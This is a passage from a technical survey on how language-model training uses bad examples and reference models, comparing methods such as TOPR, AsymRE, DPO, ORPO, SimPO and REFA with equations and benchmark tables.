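In the default set-up, ordinary importance sampling did as well as TOPR, probably because a separate limit on gradient size kept its noise down. Le Roux and colleagues then loosened that limit and made 60% of the answers wrong. After training with ordinary importance sampling under these conditions, 31% of the model's solutions were bad, compared with 12% for the untrained model. TOPR still improved on the untrained model. Truncated importance sampling reached a slightly higher peak than TOPR but couldn't recover when correct answers had very little weight.

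They also used TOPR to train an 8B model to judge solutions to MATH problems, on 480,000 examples. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Much of the gain came from learning the required format, since the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If unreadable verdicts count as wrong, accuracy among the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%. Weighting 32 candidate solutions by the trained judge's verdicts gave the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a simple majority vote.

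### How the baseline changes training on stored samples

Arnal and colleagues use no importance weights at all. Their method, AsymRE, adjusts only the baseline $V$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[(r(y) - V)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

With a reward $r$ of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, $V = 0$ gives rejection fine-tuning and $V = 1$ trains on wrong answers only. On fresh samples, the baseline has no effect on the average gradient and serves only to reduce noise. On stored samples it changes where training ends. Let $\bar r$ be the old policy's average reward. The average push on the logit of answer $y$ is

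$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,(r(y) - V) \;-\; (\bar r - V)\,\pi_\theta(y)$$

If $V$ is below $\bar r$, the second term pushes an answer's logit down harder as the answer becomes more likely, as in SFT. If $V$ equals $\bar r$, the second term vanishes. Each logit then moves at a constant speed, and the answer whose logit rises fastest eventually gets all the probability. If $V$ is above $\bar r$, the second term changes sign and further raises the logit of whichever answer is already most likely.

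In a variant of the four-answer example, A starts at 0.32 and B at 0.28, and the average reward is still 0.60. The formula for the final policy in their theorem gives the following results.

| Baseline V | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
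| 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A very low baseline $V$ makes the model imitate its old mistakes as well. Raising $V$ removes these mistakes, but as $V$ approaches the average reward, a small initial lead for A grows until the model produces only A.

For a single prompt with two equally good answers, the monopoly does not reduce accuracy, but it does harm when the remaining answer is not the best one. Arnal and colleagues prove that when the baseline $V$ is below $\bar r$, retraining on the new policy's samples never lowers the average reward, but that too high a baseline can remove the best answer before training has made it more likely. In their example, there are 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1, and the starting policy earns 0.54 on average. After 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 gave lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

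They then trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MATH, with rewards of +1 and −1 and eight answers per problem. They drew new samples from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 gradient steps. The baseline was the average reward of the eight answers plus an adjustment $\delta V$. With Llama 8B, all seven runs with $\delta V = 0$ collapsed, while the seven with $\delta V = -0.1$ remained stable. Larger values of $\delta V$ made training collapse sooner, and values further below zero slowed learning.

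The adjustment that prevented the collapse is small. When four of the eight answers are correct, it changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9. This is the same as adding an SFT loss with weight 0.1 on all eight answers. The added loss is the imitation term that *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* identifies.

The loss remains unbounded at this setting because wrong answers still have a negative weight. Guaranteeing a bound would require a baseline of −1, which drops the wrong answers. The theorem by Arnal and colleagues shows that the probabilities settle when every answer has its own logit, even though the wrong answers' logits keep falling. Real networks have no such guarantee, and the regular supply of new samples probably helped.

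In tests by Arnal and colleagues, AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they call for larger experiments. Results were more mixed in a later paper, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026). In one off-policy setting, AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%. AsymRE did better on MATH-500 (79.2% against 70.2%) and GSM8K (85.8% against 80.4%), but worse on AMC 2023 (58.8% against 63.3%), AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

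### How much weight the wrong answers should have

TOPR and AsymRE seem to lead to opposite advice. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline $c$, a correct answer has weight $1-c$ and a wrong one $1+c$. If a share $p$ of the stored answers is correct, their share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

A baseline equal to the average reward makes $\tilde p$ 50%, whatever $p$ is, so AsymRE's stable range is $\tilde p$ above 50%. Le Roux and colleagues found that TOPR worked best with $\tilde p$ around 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the stored answers were correct, and that accuracy dropped markedly when $\tilde p$ was above 50%. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.7 gives a $\tilde p$ of 15%, with a weight of 0.3 on correct answers and 1.7 on wrong ones. With AsymRE's plain loss, that baseline would be far inside the range where training collapses.

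The difference comes from the importance weights. TOPR's penalty on a wrong answer shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce that answer, so a developer can make the penalty strong at the start. AsymRE's penalty doesn't shrink in this way, so the training signal from correct answers must outweigh it. Arnal and colleagues leave combining a lower baseline with importance weights to future work.

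Le Roux and colleagues got slightly better results when they balanced correct and wrong answers by choosing which ones to include rather than through the baseline. In one version, they sampled 64 answers per GSM8K problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen wrong ones. After several rounds, the model scored 79.6%, compared with 75.4% with uniform sampling. The same method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct answers to begin with.

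Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that only two ways of training on stored samples leave an already optimal policy unchanged. One is to weight whole answers by $\rho$, up to a constant factor. TOPR meets this condition for yes-or-no rewards if the optimal policy is the old one restricted to correct answers and rescaled. In that case $\rho$ is the same for every correct answer and zero for every wrong one, which matches TOPR's constant weight on correct answers and its vanishing weight on wrong ones. With graded rewards, TOPR generally doesn't meet the condition, because it would keep imitating answers that are good but not the best.

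The other way is a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. The penalty replaces the reward with $r - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which gives an answer a bonus when it is rarer than under the reference model. In the original four-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives A and B a probability of 0.46 each, C 0.07 and D 0.01. The adjusted reward is then 0.79 for all four answers. Subtracting the average leaves zero, so even training on a stored copy of C no longer changes the model. With this penalty, the model still answers wrongly 8% of the time.

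Cao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the lower baseline. With a KL penalty and a baseline at the average, their guarantee holds only if the stored data cover every policy the model might move to. Lowering the baseline makes the method more conservative where data are sparse, and the data then need to cover only the policy the developer wants to match or beat.

All the corrections based on $\rho$ require the probability that the old policy gave each answer. *ASymPO* (2026) examines systems that lack these probabilities. GRPO's rewards add up to zero within a group, so the pushes from right and wrong answers should balance. Without the old probabilities as a common scale, an answer's contribution to the loss also depends on how unlikely it is under the current model, so one side can outweigh the other and make training unstable. A developer can avoid this by storing the probabilities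 with the answers, as in NFT.

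## Which bad examples help, and when in training

The methods described so far differ in how they penalise bad examples, but the choice of bad examples matters too. A wrong answer may be one the model often gives or would never give, and it may contain a single error or be entirely useless.

### Scoring answers with two models

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the effect of bad examples from that of good ones by fine-tuning two copies of a model on multiple-choice questions. One copy learned to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones, both with the ordinary SFT loss. To answer a test question, they gave each option $y$ the score

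$$s(y) = \log \pi_{\text{right}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

and chose the option with the highest score. The subtraction happens only at test time. Neither copy trains against anything, so the danger of an unbounded loss doesn't arise. The table gives accuracy in percent on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a passage).

| Model and test | Before training | SFT on right answers | Likelihood ratio |
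|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 bad examples. For Mistral on ARC, going from 64 to 128 bad examples added nearly 15 points in only eight more gradient steps. Doubling the number of good examples added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that in this phase one more bad example can add about ten times as much accuracy as one more good example. Results were similar when they replaced the copy trained on right answers with the untouched base model, so the extra data used to train that copy doesn't explain the gain.

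A few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model the science behind the test questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the base model already knew it but gave too much probability to plausible wrong answers. On test questions, SFT on right answers made right answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers made wrong answers much more likely. It also made right answers less likely, even though its fine-tuning data contained none.

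Another possible explanation is that wrong options have a recognisable style. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so a copy trained on the wrong endings could learn to detect machine-written text. This explanation is less convincing for ARC, where the wrong options come from exam questions.

The method chooses among given answers and can't easily generate new ones. Suppose a right answer has a log-likelihood of −5 under the first copy and −8 under the second, for a score of 3. A garbled string with log-likelihoods of −60 and −70 would score 10. This doesn't matter when every option is fluent, but a search over all possible text could select nonsense. The experiment therefore measures how much information wrong answers carry, and doesn't show that training against them would improve free generation as much.

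### Near misses and unrelated answers

Hamdan and Yuret also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, the three kinds looked like this:

| Source of the wrong answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Another option for the same question | salt water |
| A wrong answer to a different science question | reduce the energy requirements |
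| A wrong ending from HellaSwag | is playing the piano |

Near misses from the same question helped most, but the HellaSwag endings also raised accuracy, from 66% with SFT alone to 70%. This is probably because a copy of the model trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so its log-likelihood mostly reflects how common a phrase is in general. Subtracting that log-likelihood stops the model from choosing an answer just because the phrase is common. Raising accuracy further, to 81%, requires wrong answers that fit the question.

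A theorem in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives a similar result for DPO. If the preferred outputs are samples from the reference model and $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should reach, the ideal distribution of rejected outputs is

$$\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

The best outputs to reject are thus ones that the reference model often produces and the target policy rarely would. In the four-answer example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the target cuts C and D each to a quarter of their starting probability, leaving A and B at 0.45. Under the formula, 70% of the rejected outputs are then C and 10% are D. This agrees with the squeezing effect, where repeated steps against the rare mistake D moved probability to the common mistake C.

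But a rejected reply sometimes works better when it is much worse than the preferred one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that DPO worked best when the rejected reply's reward was two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of replies are worse than that. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred replies matters most, and that once the gap is wide enough, making the rejected replies worse adds little. These findings are compatible with the near-miss result, because a reply with a low reward can still be one the model is fairly likely to write, unlike a HellaSwag ending to a science question. In open-ended conversation, a small difference in reward may also be noise, whereas "salt water" is wrong even though it sounds plausible.

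### Training a model to make plausible mistakes

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce near misses instead of searching for them. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the usual reward reversed. A solution in the required format with a wrong final answer earned 1 point, plus up to 0.5 from a reward model that rated its quality and up to 0.5 from a language model that judged its reasoning. A solution with a right answer earned only the points for reasoning. A solution in the wrong format earned −1, so that the model couldn't earn points by leaving out the answer.

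They then used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred outputs were each model's own correct solutions, and the rejected ones came from the model trained to make mistakes. The table gives the average score in percent on seven benchmarks, five in maths and two in science. (These averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because the paper's own averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

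| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 33.1 | 22.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then SFT on wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO against ordinary mistakes | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO against plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible mistakes improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the paper's gap to the model given additional SFT on wrong solutions. The 7B model's average would have fallen slightly without one benchmark, ARC, where its score rose by 4.8 points.

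There is stronger evidence that plausible mistakes are better than ordinary ones. Average scores were higher with plausible mistakes on all three models, and the difference was 5 points on the smallest. Di and colleagues also applied DPO to the 7B model without reinforcement learning first, which raised its maths average from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they left the reward model's rating out of the generator's training, the maths average was 32.3%, below the starting level. When they no longer required the bad examples to have wrong answers, it fell to 27.0%, presumably because DPO was then training the model against many correct solutions.

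The two kinds of mistake also differed in content. A language model classified most ordinary mistakes as errors of logic. It classified the plausible ones more often as errors of knowledge, such as a misstated theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues also report that their reward model rated plausible mistakes almost as highly as correct solutions. This is weaker evidence of plausibility, because they had trained the generator to raise that rating.

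### Why a wrong solution can be worth imitating

Tian and colleagues instead trained models to imitate wrong solutions. This can help because a solution is labeled wrong based on its final answer, while the SFT loss applies to every token, including those in correct steps. In one of their training examples, a graph shows the distance a driver has covered between 6 and 11 a.m. The vertical axis is labeled 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 at every second gridline, so each gridline represents 20 miles, but the model treats each as 40. It then correctly reads the final point as eight gridlines up, counts five hours, checks that the hourly distances add up to its total, and divides 320 by 5 to get 64 miles per hour instead of 32.

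A model that imitates this solution learns one error about a particular graph and several sound steps that would work on other problems. Penalising the whole solution can suppress those steps too, so some methods penalise only part of a wrong answer. *Cliff* (2026) has a teacher model find the first mistake, then penalises only the steps from there on. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reduces the penalty on tokens in a wrong answer when it estimates that penalising them would also make correct answers less likely.

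Partly correct reasoning probably explains only some of the benefit of imitating wrong solutions, because 71% of the supposedly wrong maths solutions seem to be grading errors (the answer key was wrong, or the checker failed to read a correct answer). Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the figure was only 23%, and the advantage over training on right solutions was much smaller. On unfamiliar tasks, models trained on wrong maths solutions had an average advantage of 12.0 points in general reasoning, while models trained on wrong MMLU solutions had an average advantage of 2.0 points in maths. The 14B and 32B models had no advantage in maths. The two experiments used different tests, but the smaller advantage with MMLU is what one would expect if grading errors caused much of the original effect.

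Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to the greater variety of wrong solutions, which take the model longer to fit and make it less likely to memorise a few templates. A model's average entropy while reasoning about unfamiliar problems was 0.92 after training on wrong maths solutions and 0.67 after training on right ones. The team then trained on both kinds with GLOW, a method that gives more weight to solutions whose loss has fallen little since the previous pass. Early in training, 75–80% of the most heavily weighted solutions were wrong. Compared with plain SFT on the same mixture, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's maths average from 52.7% to 55.2% and its general reasoning average from 65.6% to 67.3%.

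Other tests of imitating wrong solutions have had mixed results. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), imitating only a weak teacher's wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 30.7% to 43.8%, more than imitating all the teacher's solutions did. But a 14B model scored higher after imitating right solutions (53.5%) than wrong ones (50.3%). On questions about a given passage, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that training on wrong solutions alone did worse than training on right ones or on both.

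The SFT results of Di and colleagues follow the pattern that Tian and colleagues found, but with smaller gains. Imitating wrong solutions lowered the maths average of all three models. It raised the average of the two science benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.3 points for two models and lowered it by 1.2 points for the third.

Wrong solutions may help simply because they add more training text in a useful form. When *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) replaced the wrong solutions in a training set with additional correct ones, the general reasoning score was 43.4, almost the same as the 43.7 with the wrong ones included. *Shape of Thought* (2025) finds that a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers can teach a student model more than correct human-written ones. It attributes this partly to model-written text being closer to what the student already writes. In *Interpretable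 Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on wrong reasoning followed by right answers gave the most accurate final answers on one dataset, though their reasoning steps were less accurate. The paper suggests that the models learned the structure of the reasoning but not its content.

### Endpoint probing

The effect of a bad example can also change as training goes on. Wang and colleagues measure this with a technique they call endpoint probing. They take the fully trained model and record its answers to prompts outside the training data. These answers are the endpoints. They then go back to earlier checkpoints and test whether a training step at that stage would have made the endpoints more likely. With $L_{\text{end}}$ for the SFT loss on the endpoints and $L$ for the part of the training loss under study, the score is the inner product of two gradients:

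$$\delta = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L$$

A positive score means a small step on $L$ moves the model towards its eventual answers. Because gradients add up, good and bad examples can be scored separately even when the model trains on both at once. In tests with DPO and PPO, the scores matched the actual effect of a single step almost perfectly.

Suppose the final model in the four-answer example always gives A. At the start of training, a step against C scores 0.35 and a step against D scores 0.05, so penalising C, the common mistake, moves the model much further towards A. A step towards B scores −0.30 even though B is correct. A negative score means only that the step leads away from where this training run ended, not that the step is harmful.

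| Method | Push from good examples | Push from bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | none used | towards the endpoints |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | towards | no clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | towards early, away later | away early, towards later |
| PPO and GRPO | towards | away |

NPO's result is roughly as expected, since only bad examples move the model. NPO's alignment with the endpoints also weakened during training. DPO's result on prompts from another dataset is more surprising. With Qwen3-1.7B, good and bad examples swapped roles between steps 120 and 150. The swap also occurred when DPO trained on fresh samples, so stored data alone doesn't cause it.

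Wang and colleagues interpret a push away from the endpoints as useful restraint. Win rates fell when they removed either the rejected replies early in DPO training or the preferred replies later. A simpler explanation for the second result is that a model trained only against rejected replies has nothing left to imitate.

For PPO and GRPO, the paper suggests that penalties keep the model exploring alternatives to its current best answers, but acknowledges that the scores don't establish this. The final answers probably share much of their wording with both the good and the bad samples, so raising the probability of a good sample and lowering that of a bad one would push the probability of the final answers in opposite directions, whether or not the model found anything better.

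### Changing the weight during training

Wang and colleagues used these results to design training schedules. Their version of DPO splits the loss into a part for preferred replies and a part for rejected ones, and shifts the weight from the first to the second:

$$L = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,L^{+}_{\text{DPO}} + 2\lambda_t\,L^{-}_{\text{DPO}}$$

Setting $\lambda_t = 1/2$ gives ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule keeps $\lambda_t$ at 0 until step 100, then raises it steadily to 1 by step 200. The model therefore trains only on preferred replies at first and only against rejected ones at the end.

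On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT version of Qwen3-1.7B, while several other schedules of the same form won between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, ordinary DPO won 67.1% and the other schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. Since many schedules worked, the gain doesn't depend on choosing one particular schedule. But the win rates aren't corrected for length, so longer replies could account for part of the gain.

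The schedule for Qwen3-1.7B is hard to reconcile with the idea of useful restraint, because it removes each kind of reply in roughly the phase where removing it had lowered the win rate. Part of the conflict may arise because the earlier test measured the effect of leaving out rejected replies before later training could make up for the omission.

Another possible reason why starting with the preferred replies works is that imitating them makes the rejected replies more likely too, as Hong and colleagues found. By the time the penalties begin, the rejected replies would then be closer to what the model might write, so penalising them would cause less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, running SFT on both kinds of reply before DPO, works on the same principle. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also gradually strengthens its penalties on individual tokens to avoid instability early in training.

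The schedules for PPO and GRPO are less convincing. Wang and colleagues report gains for every model, but some of the selected schedules hardly differ from ordinary training. The weight on bad examples never changes by more than 0.1% for Gemma4-E4B with GRPO, or by more than 1% for Qwen3-1.7B with PPO. Changes that small are unlikely to improve a model for the reason given, so chance or the choice of checkpoint may explain those gains. The schedules for other models make much larger changes, but in opposite directions. For Llama3-8B with PPO, the weight drops almost to zero for part of every ten-step cycle, while for Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, it can rise by up to 80% as the model solves more problems on every attempt.

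The best time for penalties may also depend on where the bad examples come from. In the programming experiments by Decugis and colleagues, giving failures extra weight brought fast gains early in training but did harm later, the reverse of what the DPO schedules suggest. Those failures were fresh samples from the model, so the data included its most common mistakes from the first step, and the model didn't have to learn to write them first.

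## What the reference model does in each method, and what can replace it

DPO, KTO, BCO and NPO compare the policy with a frozen reference model, and PMPO uses one in a penalty term. Several other methods that learn from bad outputs don't use one. A reference model can provide the baseline from which the loss measures change, determine when the loss stops raising or lowering an output's probability, and keep the probabilities of unlabelled outputs close to its own.

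### The three jobs

Raw log-likelihoods are a poor measure of progress. Suppose a good answer of 200 tokens has a log-likelihood of −150 and a bad answer of 80 tokens has one of −60. Most of the gap comes from length. If the reference model assigns the same log-likelihoods, both implied rewards are zero. When training moves the log-likelihoods to −140 and −70, the rewards become +10 and −10, which is progress even though the bad answer is still more likely.

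The implied reward also controls when the push on an example fades, as in DPO and NPO.

The reference model sets the zero point of the implied reward and determines how the push on each example fades. Both roles affect only the size of each example's gradient. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$. If the loss is linear in the implied reward, as in the linear variant of KTO, the reference model drops out of the gradient.

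To keep the probabilities of unlabelled outputs close to the reference model's, the loss needs a term that includes those outputs, such as the KL penalty in PMPO or Quark. This term changes the direction of a training step as well as its size.

DPO is an intermediate case. Its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty over all outputs, but its loss contains the reference model's probabilities only for the outputs in the preference pairs. With a limited dataset, nothing in the loss keeps the probabilities of other outputs close to the reference model's.

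### Pairs and reference models are separate requirements

With a preference pair, a method can compare the probabilities that one model gives to two outputs. An implied reward compares the probability that the trained model gives to an output with the probability that the reference model gives to it. A method can use either comparison, both or neither.

| | No reference model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
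| Single outputs | SFT | KTO |
| Preference pairs | ORPO, SimPO | DPO |

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds a comparison between the two outputs to the SFT loss. With $\bar p$ for the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar p(y^{+}) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\bar p(y^{+})/(1-\bar p(y^{+}))}{\bar p(y^{-})/(1-\bar p(y^{-}))}\right)$$

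ORPO's SFT term restrains the model, because it raises the loss if the preferred output becomes less likely. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes this term as regularisation. Hong and colleagues gave the term that compares preferred and rejected outputs a weight $\lambda$ of only 0.1 to 0.25 for models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. When they trained OPT-350M with a weight of 1, the rejected outputs became less likely, while the log-probability of the preferred ones was about the same as under SFT alone.

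ORPO uses a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of probabilities to make the penalty milder. Suppose the preferred output has $\bar p = 0.6$ and the logarithm of the ratio must reach 2. The rejected output's $\bar p$ must then fall to 0.08 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.17 with a ratio of odds. The difference almost disappears when both outputs are unlikely, since odds and probabilities are then nearly equal.

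ORPO also made the answers to a given prompt less varied. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT and DPO. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving variety as one reason for having a reference model, so ORPO's lack of one may contribute to this result. In a test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO lowered an SFT model's score on GSM8K from 39.0% to 36.5% but slightly raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard.

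SimPO, or simple preference optimization, has no SFT term. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing a reply's log-likelihood by its length, as SimPO does, partly replaces the baseline that a reference model provides. In DPO, the effect of length partly cancels because a long reply is unlikely under both the trained model and the reference model. The correlation between a reply's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without either correction, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

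The margin $\gamma$ helps determine when the push fades. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, both within the recommended ranges, the push is at half its maximum when the preferred output's tokens are on average 1.65 times as likely as the rejected output's. It falls below 5% of the maximum when they are 7.4 times as likely.

Nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model close to its starting point. As with DPO, the good and bad outputs can both become less likely without changing the loss. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a SimPO model could in principle degenerate while reaching a low loss, although they saw no collapse with proper tuning. They attribute the small drift they measured to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models.

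In the SimPO paper's experiments, SimPO did better than the methods with a reference model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. "Base" models had undergone only SFT on public data, and "Instruct" models were ready-made assistants.

| Training | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
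| None | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which makes the comparison fairer. The margin and the division by length both contributed to SimPO's lead, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model. ORPO, which also has no reference model, scored below DPO in all four columns. SimPO's advantage also depends on the task and the model. In Li's GSM8K tests, it scored far below DPO on the two smaller models.

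### How a reference model shifts the optimum

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, argue that a reference model can prevent the policy from learning what the ratings imply. They analyse InfoNCA, a loss for prompts with several rated answers. InfoNCA turns the ratings into a target distribution over those answers. It then trains the ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, rescaled to sum to one, to match the target. At the optimum,

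$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Without the reference model, the policy matches the target itself. An invented case with only two answers shows the difference.

| Answer | Target | Reference model | Optimum with reference | Optimum without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The ratings favour A over B by three to one, but the reference model gives B four times as often as A, so the trained policy still gives B more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that, for the same reason, DPO's optimum can favour the wrong answer when feedback is contradictory.

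The argument for the reference model is that the loss should measure preferences relative to that model's probabilities. These reflect grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned, while ratings cover only what the raters compared. Using the reference model also gives the loss a more realistic target. Suppose that before training, a detailed answer A has a log-likelihood of −100 and a short answer B has −10. Without the reference model, making A three times as likely as B means changing the difference between their log-likelihoods by 91 nats. With it, the odds of A relative to B only need to triple from their starting value, which takes 1.1 nats.

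Dividing by length removes much of this problem, but a correct explanation full of rare technical terms can still have a lower average log-likelihood than a fluent, empty one.

Both optima also leave the probabilities of unrated answers unconstrained. In a real model, A and B could have probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 and still match a three-to-one target, while almost all the probability is on text that nobody rated.

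Gupta and colleagues don't recommend simply deleting the reference model from InfoNCA, because the resulting loss still trains the model to produce low-rated answers some of the time. Their own loss compares all the good answers $Y^{+}$ with all the bad ones $Y^{-}$:

$$L = -\log \frac{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}} \bar p(y)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y\in Y^{+}} \bar p(y)^{\beta} + \gamma \sum_{y\in Y^{-}} \bar p(y)^{\beta}}$$

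Here $\gamma$ is the weight on bad answers. The loss approaches its minimum of zero as the probabilities of bad answers approach zero relative to those of good answers.

They add a penalty on ending an answer early. Longer coherent answers tend to have higher average token probabilities, so a model could lower a bad answer's average log-likelihood by cutting it short. With stored data this can only happen indirectly, because a gradient step cannot shorten the stored answers.

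On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B Base trained with the best version of REFA won 24.6% of comparisons, and Llama-3-8B Base won 26.6%. Both win rates were higher than with SimPO. Some of the gain may come from richer data, because REFA trained on a set of rated answers per prompt, while SimPO used one pair.

### Keeping the reference model only where it helps

The shifted optimum also affects training before it ends. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected output. Suppose the rejected output starts $e^3$ (about 20) times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces this to $e^1$ (about 2.7). With $\beta = 1$, DPO's weight on the pair has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still gives the rejected output a higher probability than the preferred one.

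Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the preferred output had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs. A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues report that a model already trained with SimPO still favoured the rejected output in about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs. They compared total log-likelihoods, so some of those preferred outputs may be less likely only because they are longer.

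HyPO changes DPO only where the reference model gives the rejected output a higher probability than the preferred one. For those pairs, it sets the reference model's log-ratio between the two outputs to zero. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. The reported average relative improvement over DPO is 41.2% on instruction-following benchmarks, with no extra computation. This suggests that DPO's weakness is its reliance on the reference model for every pair, rather than its use of one at all.

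Some evidence suggests that removing the reference model completely, as SimPO does, is harmful. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 45.4% accuracy after SimPO and 47.1% after DPO, and was more overconfident after SimPO. A gap of 1.7 points on one model is weak evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that SimPO can be less stable under aggressive training, but also that DPO's fixed reference model becomes less relevant as the policy changes.

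*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also uses the reference model as a source of bad examples. It keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty, modelled on NPO or SimNPO, on the answer the reference model produces by choosing the most likely token at each step. That answer may not be bad, so the method depends on the starting model having habits that training should remove.

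### Replacing the reference model with explicit limits

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and add separate terms to prevent the damage that SimPO can cause. Let $\Delta$ be the preferred output's average log-likelihood minus the rejected one's. Their loss is

$$L = -\lambda_w \log \pi_\theta(y^{+}) + \lambda_l\, \mathbb{E}_{t \in y^{-}}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta)^{2.5}\big] + \max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\,\sigma(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s))$$

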